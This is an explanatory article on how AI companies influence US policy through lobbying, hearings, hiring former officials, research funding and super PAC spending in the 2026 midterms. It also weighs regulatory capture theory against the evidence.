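# Industry influence on AI rules and the technical knowledge needed to judge it

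## What are industry influence, regulatory capture and technical literacy?

Industry influence on AI policy is the effect that companies with a financial stake in AI have on the laws, standards and official decisions that govern it. The most important of these companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train some of the most capable AI models. They lobby legislators, advise agencies and campaign in public. They also know far more about their models than the officials and voters who must decide what to do about them, so any study of their influence has to consider how much technical knowledge an outsider needs to judge a proposed rule.

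The dispute is most intense in the United States. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and give the government power to block the training or release of a model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs but the makers of small custom models cannot. Critics on the left and right had voiced related suspicions in September. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supported regulation but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thought "capture" was the wrong word for rules that big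 business itself had created.

### Who takes part

Frontier developers are one of several commercial groups involved in AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of regulatory capture in American AI policy, also lists chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, data suppliers, businesses that deploy AI, venture capital firms, trade associations and hired lobbyists. These groups do not all want the same thing. For example, an investor in start-ups may fear a compliance cost that a large developer would hardly notice.

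*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, points out that think tanks, campaign groups and academics try to shape policy, as companies do, and that a regulator can end up serving a special interest other than the industry. Some of the money in American elections goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates.

The public side consists of legislatures, the agencies that apply their laws, and standards bodies, which write the technical specifications that laws often rely on. The movement of staff between these bodies and the companies is known as the revolving door. The level of government also matters because Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. Under floor preemption, stricter state laws remain in force.

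### Where a rule takes shape

A company can influence a law before anyone drafts it by shaping what lawmakers think the problem is. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and their accounts of what AI had done and would do served as arguments for particular forms of governance. If such a hearing convinces legislators that the danger comes from how customers use a model, they will probably write rules for customers.

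The next stage is drafting, where a number or a phrase can decide whom a rule covers. Some AI laws apply only above a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Raising the threshold means the law covers fewer developers. Drafting is also hard to observe from outside. Before a draft executive order in May 2026, some Trump administration officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The order the president signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the White House reportedly edited the order to respond to industry concerns. But *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy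 Press, 2026) notes that the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, so the changes between May and June cannot explain that provision.

When an American agency writes a regulation under an existing law, it usually has to publish a draft and invite written comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) treats these comments as a way for evidence to reach regulators. Companies can also overwhelm an agency by organising large numbers of comments that all make the same case.

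Standards are duller but may matter more. A law might require "adequate testing" and leave a committee of engineers to decide what that means. Companies supply many of those engineers, and a company that dislikes the committee's direction can stall its work.

A strict rule can still fail at the last stage, enforcement, if the regulator lacks regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal powers and access to information that a public body needs to do its job. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that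 CAISI had the people and tools to keep up.

### The governance models in dispute

Five regulatory models recur in the debate. They differ in when a public authority intervenes and how much it needs to know at that point.

Voluntary commitments require the least government involvement. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, bring in an external auditor and form a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism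 for enforcing it.

Transparency duties make part of such a promise legally binding. A developer must publish or report certain facts, such as its safety procedures or serious incidents, but can still release any model it likes. Audit requirements add an independent evaluator that tests the developer's models or safety claims. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Illinois has enacted the first American law to require annual third-party audits of large AI models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

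Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. Beier and MacCarthy would make the licence depend on an audit, in which approved auditors check each frontier model against standards from a neutral technical agency. Under their plan, an audit counts as approved after a set time. This keeps developers from waiting indefinitely, but it also means an overworked agency can approve audits by default.

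Liability law instead applies after harm occurs, when whoever suffered it can sue. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the ordinary law of negligence, contract and fraud can deal with AI, and that statutes aimed at one technology become outdated and entrench dominant companies. OpenAI already faces a suit over a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer fraud statute and argue that it is no defence that the system acted autonomously. Courts can examine an event that has happened, which is easier than predicting one. But compensation is little help if the harm is very large or nobody can trace it to a model.

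### From Stigler to information capture

Political scientists and historians had been describing agencies dominated by the companies they regulated since at least the 1950s. George Stigler offered an economic explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (or promote complementary ones), and fix prices. Subsidies attract new firms that share the money, a problem that control over entry avoids. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

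Democracies often grant such requests when they ought to refuse them. Stigler's explanation is that the industry has more reason to follow the issue than the public does. He put the cost of America's oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more. Over roughly 200 million people, that is about $25 each, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile, whereas the oil companies had good reason to spend money on lobbying and campaigns. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson, the economist who argued that small groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

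One of his two statistical tests concerned trucks. In the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and the railways, which were losing short-distance freight to them, wanted strict limits. Across 48 states Stigler fitted the equation

weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks on farms) + *c* × (average length of rail haul) + *d* × (share of roads with a good surface)

If organised interests shape the rules, *b* and *c* should be positive, because farmers want heavy trucks and railways with long hauls are less threatened by them. Good roads should also raise the weight limit, because they withstand the weight better. For four-wheel trucks, all three predictions held, and the three factors together accounted for about half the variation between states. An extra 100 miles of average haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher.

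The railways' influence is not the only possible explanation for this pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, describe the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's rival explanation that states with long hauls may have fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks put fewer people at risk. A legislature that cared only about the public could therefore have made the same rules. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. The same difficulty arises with AI, where a rule that benefits OpenAI may also benefit everyone else.

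Later events did not fit the bolder version of Stigler's thesis. Within a decade or so, the US government had deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the barriers to entry he had emphasised, and had introduced new environmental and consumer rules over industry's objections. By then Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, had reworked the theory so that regulators weigh consumers' support against industry's. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes a point he added later, that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. This bears directly on Sacks's complaint. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one.

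Later scholars widened the theory by recognising that an industry may want less regulation as well as more, and by looking beyond money and votes to what officials know and whom they trust. Information capture is influence that a company gains by controlling what policymakers know. The company can set the agenda, withhold facts or supply more than anyone can digest; the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term in 2010 for the last of these. Wei and colleagues, following the law professor James Kwak, describe cultural capture as the readiness of officials to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, know socially or look up to. It requires no payment or threat, and neither form of capture requires anyone to be corrupt.

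Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that legislators wrote without industry influence and good laws that industry lobbied for. The harmful outcome can be a rule that shuts out competitors, as in Stigler. It can also be a rule too weak to protect the public, no rule at all, a sound law that nobody enforces, or a poor federal law that preempts better state laws. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules than about barriers to entry.

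By this definition, Sacks's claim of capture was premature. Congress has not enacted Amodei's plan, and the two sides disagree about whether the protection would justify the burden on small developers. Similarly, evidence that companies got the text of the June executive order changed would show influence, but anyone who calls it capture would also need to show that the change left the public worse off.

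### Interests, expertise and technical literacy

Arguments about capture often become arguments about motive. A conflict of interest exists when someone who advises or judges on a matter stands to gain or lose by the outcome, whatever that person believes. Amodei has one when he proposes audits that his company can afford, even if he is sincere. He says Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Those delays are expensive, so they are some evidence of sincerity, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Venture capitalists who warn that safety rules will crush start-ups have one too, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some capture accusations that serve the accuser. Beier and MacCarthy's article carries a disclosure that Google is an unrestricted donor to the Brookings Institution, which published it.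 That is a reason to check the article's argument, but it isn't enough to reject it.

Excluding AI companies from rulemaking would remove their conflict of interest, but also most of the expertise. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge and insight into what is happening inside the companies. Regulators have an acute need for this in AI because of information asymmetry, which means that one side knows much more than the other about the matter being decided. According to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, developers often keep key information to themselves, and tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in use. In November 2026, the public learned from journalists that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies'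 strongest internal models were unsafe to release.

An agency in this position has to ask the companies it oversees what their products can do, and information capture can begin with that request. Dickinson sees this dependence as another reason for lawmakers to hold back. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* and want Congress to create a new expert agency. Government Transformation, in *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may expose people to harm if they act late, but may write bad rules if they act without understanding the technology.

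Technical literacy would reduce this dependence. Here the term means understanding how AI systems are built, tested and used well enough to question a claim about them, but not necessarily well enough to build one. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to help testers design a pathogen. A technically literate official would ask how long the testers tried, whether they had the version that customers will use, and whether the model's safeguards were switched on. This doesn't require a degree in machine learning, but it does take time, which most voters have little reason to spend. Stigler recognized this problem in 1971 and expected politics to overlook fewer of the public's weaker preferences if citizens could inform themselves more easily.

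## Through which channels do AI developers influence policy?

AI developers shape what officials know, meet them in private, hire them, fund research, try to win over journalists and help write technical standards. They can influence policy in these ways without spending anything on elections, and most of this activity leaves little public record.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Because the public record is thin, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who work in AI policy in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

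| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping what researchers study and conclude | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for expertise or fame | 7 |
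| Media capture | Influencing how journalists cover AI | 7 |

Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time. Most did not believe industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had.

These numbers show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changes a law. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers.

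This account is also almost three years old. One expert thought developers weren't yet using regulation to keep out rivals because they hadn't commercialised their products, but OpenAI and Anthropic are now preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts disagreed in 2024 about whether the revolving door between government and industry mattered, and both companies have since recruited senior people from government. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) describes OpenAI's in-house lobbying team, which is modelled on a political campaign and includes recruits from Meta, TikTok and Google. Industry-funded super PACs have also made election spending a far more important channel of influence.

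### Private meetings and Senate hearings

Lobbyists find it easy to get meetings partly because politicians fear that a refusal will look like a snub. One expert cited a count showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

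Private access can also let a company choose which official hears its case. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon took safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon is one of Anthropic's backers, and its concerns may have been sound. But a university laboratory with the same concerns would probably have struggled to reach a cabinet secretary.

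Hearings are easier to study. Leach analysed six Senate hearings, in which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. In the paper's appendix, Leach labels eight of them as belonging only to the technology industry, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Three more combined industry ties with academic or ethics research, and two had left the industry. The other eight were four academics, three media representatives and New Hampshire's secretary of state. By these labels, the witnesses were more mixed than Leach suggests in calling them overwhelmingly industry representatives. Some were critics of the companies, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

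The media representatives had interests of their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists media companies among the established groups whose income AI threatens, along with lawyers, schools and the healthcare industry.

Leach found three assumptions that witnesses and senators shared:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that future tools would help cure cancer, and said that current ones could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification.
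- **Its development is inevitable.** Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and did not think a pause would happen.
- **American companies are defending American values.** Senator Chris Coons contrasted AI that strengthens democracy with AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

In Leach's account, industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators adopted them, but the order of events doesn't always fit. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the "genie in the bottle", two hearings before Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, used the same image. The estimate that human-level AI would be worth $14 quadrillion or more came from an academic, Russell. The senators may have picked up these beliefs from companies before the hearings, but transcripts cannot show that. A forecast can also suit the company making it without being a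 misunderstanding.

### Agenda-setting and missing information

A company can set the agenda by offering officials a ready-made solution. At the first hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Anthropic did something similar in 2023 when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for its own models, though it did not ask for a law. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared that such voluntary policies would become the template for regulation. That isn't necessarily bad, because a published policy gives regulators a starting point they can criticise, but there is a risk that nobody will ask what the company left out.

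Companies can also steer a debate toward technical details, where they have the advantage. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about such details, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. The military knows the figures better and can always produce more. Officials need some technical detail to write a workable rule, but a hearing about how to measure bias in a chatbot's answers may never address whether the police should use the chatbot at all.

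Withholding information has a similar effect. One expert cited GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI disclosed less about it than about its earlier models, at a time when developers normally published some of the missing data. Others complained that companies would not say what data they had used for training. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a method from competitors or attackers. But a company that withholds such facts can still publicise its best examples of responsible use, which make regulation look less necessary.

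### The race with China and other narratives

Companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation could make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. The argument is effective because it turns a dispute about one industry's costs into a question of national security. At the hearing on election deepfakes, Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, said that something had to be done but warned senators against adopting China's regulations.

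Barnett (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry in *The Closing Window*. Barnett accepts that a country that slows down alone may fall behind, and therefore wants the United States and China to be able to agree on limits that each can verify. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper's purpose is to keep open the option of restraining AI development, so this account of the race is also part of a case for a policy. Neither account shows whether a particular rule, such as an annual audit, would delay American developers enough to matter.

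In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count such narratives and the conduct they are used to justify. They listed 27 patterns, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and "playing victim". Two researchers independently labelled each of 100 news articles, settled their disagreements by discussion, and found 249 instances. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race, came third.

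The totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from periods around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 were articles the researchers had shared among themselves. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories. News stories may underreport lobbying because reporters can attend a summit speech more easily than a private dinner.

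The labels also required a good deal of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Many of the 249 instances concern companies that ignored or stretched existing law, for example on copyright or privacy, which matters for enforcement but is not always an attempt to change policy. The researchers recorded the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a justification for capture without testing whether the rule in question would stifle it. The study makes no claim about what these instances caused, and it is most useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for.

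### The revolving door

In an early case, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a public policy executive at Microsoft. When Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums in 2023, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives there. In Europe, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI start-up Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have covered the company.

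Frontier developers now hire from government on a larger scale. In June 2026 OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, whom The Next Web (2026) describes as a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) reports that he would help shape the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance. OpenAI later hired former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll (Carter, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*, 2026). Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, was once chief of staff to California's governor (Jenner & Block, *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*, 2026). The company has also hired George Osborne, the former British chancellor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push*, 2025). Anthropic put Chris Liddell,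 a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, on its board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026).

AI companies have an obvious reason to hire government officials. In Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points to the government's power over federal contracts, export controls and supply-chain designations. The Pentagon used the last of these powers when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the decision in September. Nie Duncan adds that officials may want to take part in a historic share sale, or may believe they can shape AI governance better from inside a lab.

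Democrats have moved to AI companies too. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 98 senior Biden administration officials who went on to work for AI companies or sit on their boards. The project is a campaign group and defines the industry broadly, including chip makers, consultancies and some venture capital firms. It also doesn't report how many senior officials left government in total, so we can't tell whether AI companies attract an unusual share of them.

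A former official knows how government works and whom to call. Hiring one can make a company better at getting its way, though it can also help the company understand what the public wants from it. Ball had often criticised both the AI industry and the government. It would be more worrying if officials still in office went easy on a company because they hoped to work there, and lists of appointments cannot show that.

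People also move from AI companies into government. The government hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, its AI testing centre, which needs people with that kind of experience. The White House forced him out after four days, partly because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

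### Personal ties and status

Some influence depends on personal connections. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* (2026) reports that Jessica Schumer would handle government relations for OpenAI in the Northeast. She had done similar work for Amazon in New York, so her experience alone could explain the appointment. The family tie is still a reason for disclosure when OpenAI lobbies her father or his staff.

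Status gives AI developers influence even without personal connections. A European think-tank employee told Wei and colleagues that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another expert described executives who dismiss outside critics as out of date and say that only people who build AI understand it. Fame can also give a company access to politicians when it is in political trouble. Although Anthropic had spent much of 2026 in conflict with the administration, Amodei attended a lunch for AI executives with Trump and had dinner with him.

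### Universities and think tanks

Industry influences research through money, computing power and jobs. Companies endow professorships, sponsor doctorates, and pay universities to release staff from teaching. Few universities can afford the computers needed to study the largest models, so academics work with companies that own them, often on questions that suit those companies. Students who hope to work for a developer also have a reason not to antagonise it. The former congressional staffer observed that a company can support people who already agree with it. Their work may be honest, but the company's support means they produce more of it.

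*Brainrot* shows what a lopsided research agenda might look like. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading technical AI conferences. In 2025, more than 2,000 papers, about 12% of the total, concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. Chatbot makers have little commercial reason to encourage research that might persuade people to use chatbots less. But industry influence is only one of five explanations Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest. Harms to thinking and mental health are also hard to measure, and academics under pressure to publish may choose easier subjects.

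Critics of the industry have funders too. Birhane and colleagues' laboratory receives money from the MacArthur Foundation and several other philanthropies, and gifts from supporters of the research organisation RAND funded Wei and colleagues' study. Think tanks that favour regulation can raise the same concern. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a technology adviser to President Biden, brought in staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. They may have believed in the policies regardless of the funding, as many academics with industry grants do, but in both cases readers need to know who paid.

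Industry also funds people with real expertise. The former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked to prevent cybercrime. They gave lawmakers useful information mixed with points that served the company. A committee without its own experts would have had trouble separating the two.

### News coverage, advertising and standards

Journalists depend on companies for much of their information about AI. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles in which corporate figures were by far the most quoted, and nobody from civil society was in the top 25. However, two of Wei and colleagues' experts said that some outlets were strongly hostile to technology companies. Companies can also reach the public without journalists. The trade association TechNet spent $25 million on a campaign about the good uses of AI. In a more troubling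 case mentioned by Barnett, an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

Standards bodies get much less coverage, and a consumer group may not be able to send anyone to their meetings. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act, shows why such drafting can matter. Industry took part, and according to Birhane and colleagues the text grew weaker at each stage until human rights protections became optional. Showing that companies caused this would require comparing each draft with what they had asked for, since participation alone does not prove it.

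## How much do AI developers spend on politics, and what has it achieved?

Six of the companies most involved in AI each spend between about $1 million and $7 million a quarter on lobbying the US government. AI companies, their executives and their investors put much larger sums into the 2026 midterm elections. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, put spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate races at $79 million. More than a quarter of that went on a single Democratic primary in New York. The candidate who received the most help in a competitive general election race lost.

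### What the lobbying filings show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table gives figures for April to June 2026 from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The comparisons come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), except those for Meta, which come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

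| Company | April–June 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | $5.9 million in July–September 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | $13.1 million in all of 2025 |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | $9.4 million in all of 2025 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $1.6 million in January–March 2026 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $4.9 million in all of 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1 million in January–March 2026 |

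The government watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter. The 23% rise implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO probably counts something extra, such as fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, so its total can't be compared directly with the table.

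Figures for Google's spending also differ. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report, gives Google about $6.5 million for the first half of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with $5.3 million for Alphabet in the second quarter alone. The trend is clearer than the exact amounts. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled in that half-year and OpenAI's nearly doubled, while Google's and Microsoft's hardly changed.

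In its filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company estimates what it spends on contacting senior federal officials about policy and on preparing for those contacts. It lists the subjects, the lobbyists and the chambers or agencies they contacted, but it doesn't have to say which official they met or what they asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), for example, lists export controls among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on, but a reader can't tell from the subject alone whether the company wanted tighter or looser controls.

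Testimony at a hearing and public comments on a draft regulation do not count as lobbying contacts. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist. The reports also exclude research grants and most advertising, so these totals omit many of the ways companies influence policy.

The totals also include lobbying on subjects other than AI, such as privacy, trade and digital taxes, because Meta's and Google's filings do not divide the money by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* instead estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

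### Two networks with opposing aims

Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Two super PAC networks dominated AI-related spending in the midterms, and each has one arm that supports Republicans and another that supports Democrats.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, supports light regulation and one national standard that preempts state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Each of those gifts is more than four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Greg Brockman, who is president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman, who is married to him, have also given it some of its largest donations.

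Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to counter Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave at least $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network's super PACs, and barred it from spending the money on elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic's contribution as restricted to policy education.

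This condition may have less effect than it appears to. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one quarter. If Anthropic's gift paid for educational work that the nonprofit would have done anyway, the gift freed other money for campaigning. Outsiders cannot check this because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors. As of April, Anthropic was its only publicly known donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

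The Intercept found that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

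Leading the Future therefore defeated its target, but the nomination went to another supporter of AI regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and still lost. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be right, but $15 million of support could also explain his rise, and one race isn't enough evidence to separate the two effects.

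### Safe seats and South Carolina

Both networks spent much less after the primaries. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) counted $50.7 million of spending on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. Sledge calculated that contested general election races had received 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

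Sledge's explanation is that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. The importance of primaries can explain more simply why the networks spent early. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it, so a donation has more effect there. Leading the Future's first three victories, in March, were in Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, where it spent at least $500,000 per candidate. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described all three winners as almost certain to reach Congress, but Laurie Buckhout, the North Carolina winner, lost to the Democratic incumbent in November. The importance of primaries does not explain why Leading the Future left so much money unspent in the autumn.

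The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Graham might have lost his seat even without AI money, since Democrats won control of Congress that night. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists Republican losses in places where AI money can hardly have mattered. In Kansas, for example, AI groups had spent only $81,000 supporting the Republican senator Roger Marshall, who also lost.

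The same problem affects Public First's claim that the results were a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Public First had some success, notably in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 opposing a Republican who lost. But it also spent $960,000 in the primary on an Alabama Republican who lost in November. According to Stan, most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. A candidate's party therefore seems to explain these results better than which network backed the candidate.

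### Why the published totals differ

Press reports and campaign groups put AI political money in the midterms at between $29 million and more than $300 million. The lowest figure, from Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026), covers only groups that promote AI and leaves out those that want stricter rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted all donations, including money not yet spent. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* included several other industries, and The Nation combined the funds of AI and crypto groups.

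| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $29 million | Spending on candidates by pro-AI groups, in a report of 30 October (Rouhandeh) |
| $59 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First to late October (The Intercept) |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs, on both sides, to 3 November (White) |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors (Campaign Legal Center) |
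| $250 million | Spending by AI and crypto super PACs to 3 November (White) |
| $294 million | Contributions from crypto, AI, Big Tech and betting corporations (Public Citizen) |
| Over $321 million | Money raised by AI and crypto super PACs (The Nation) |

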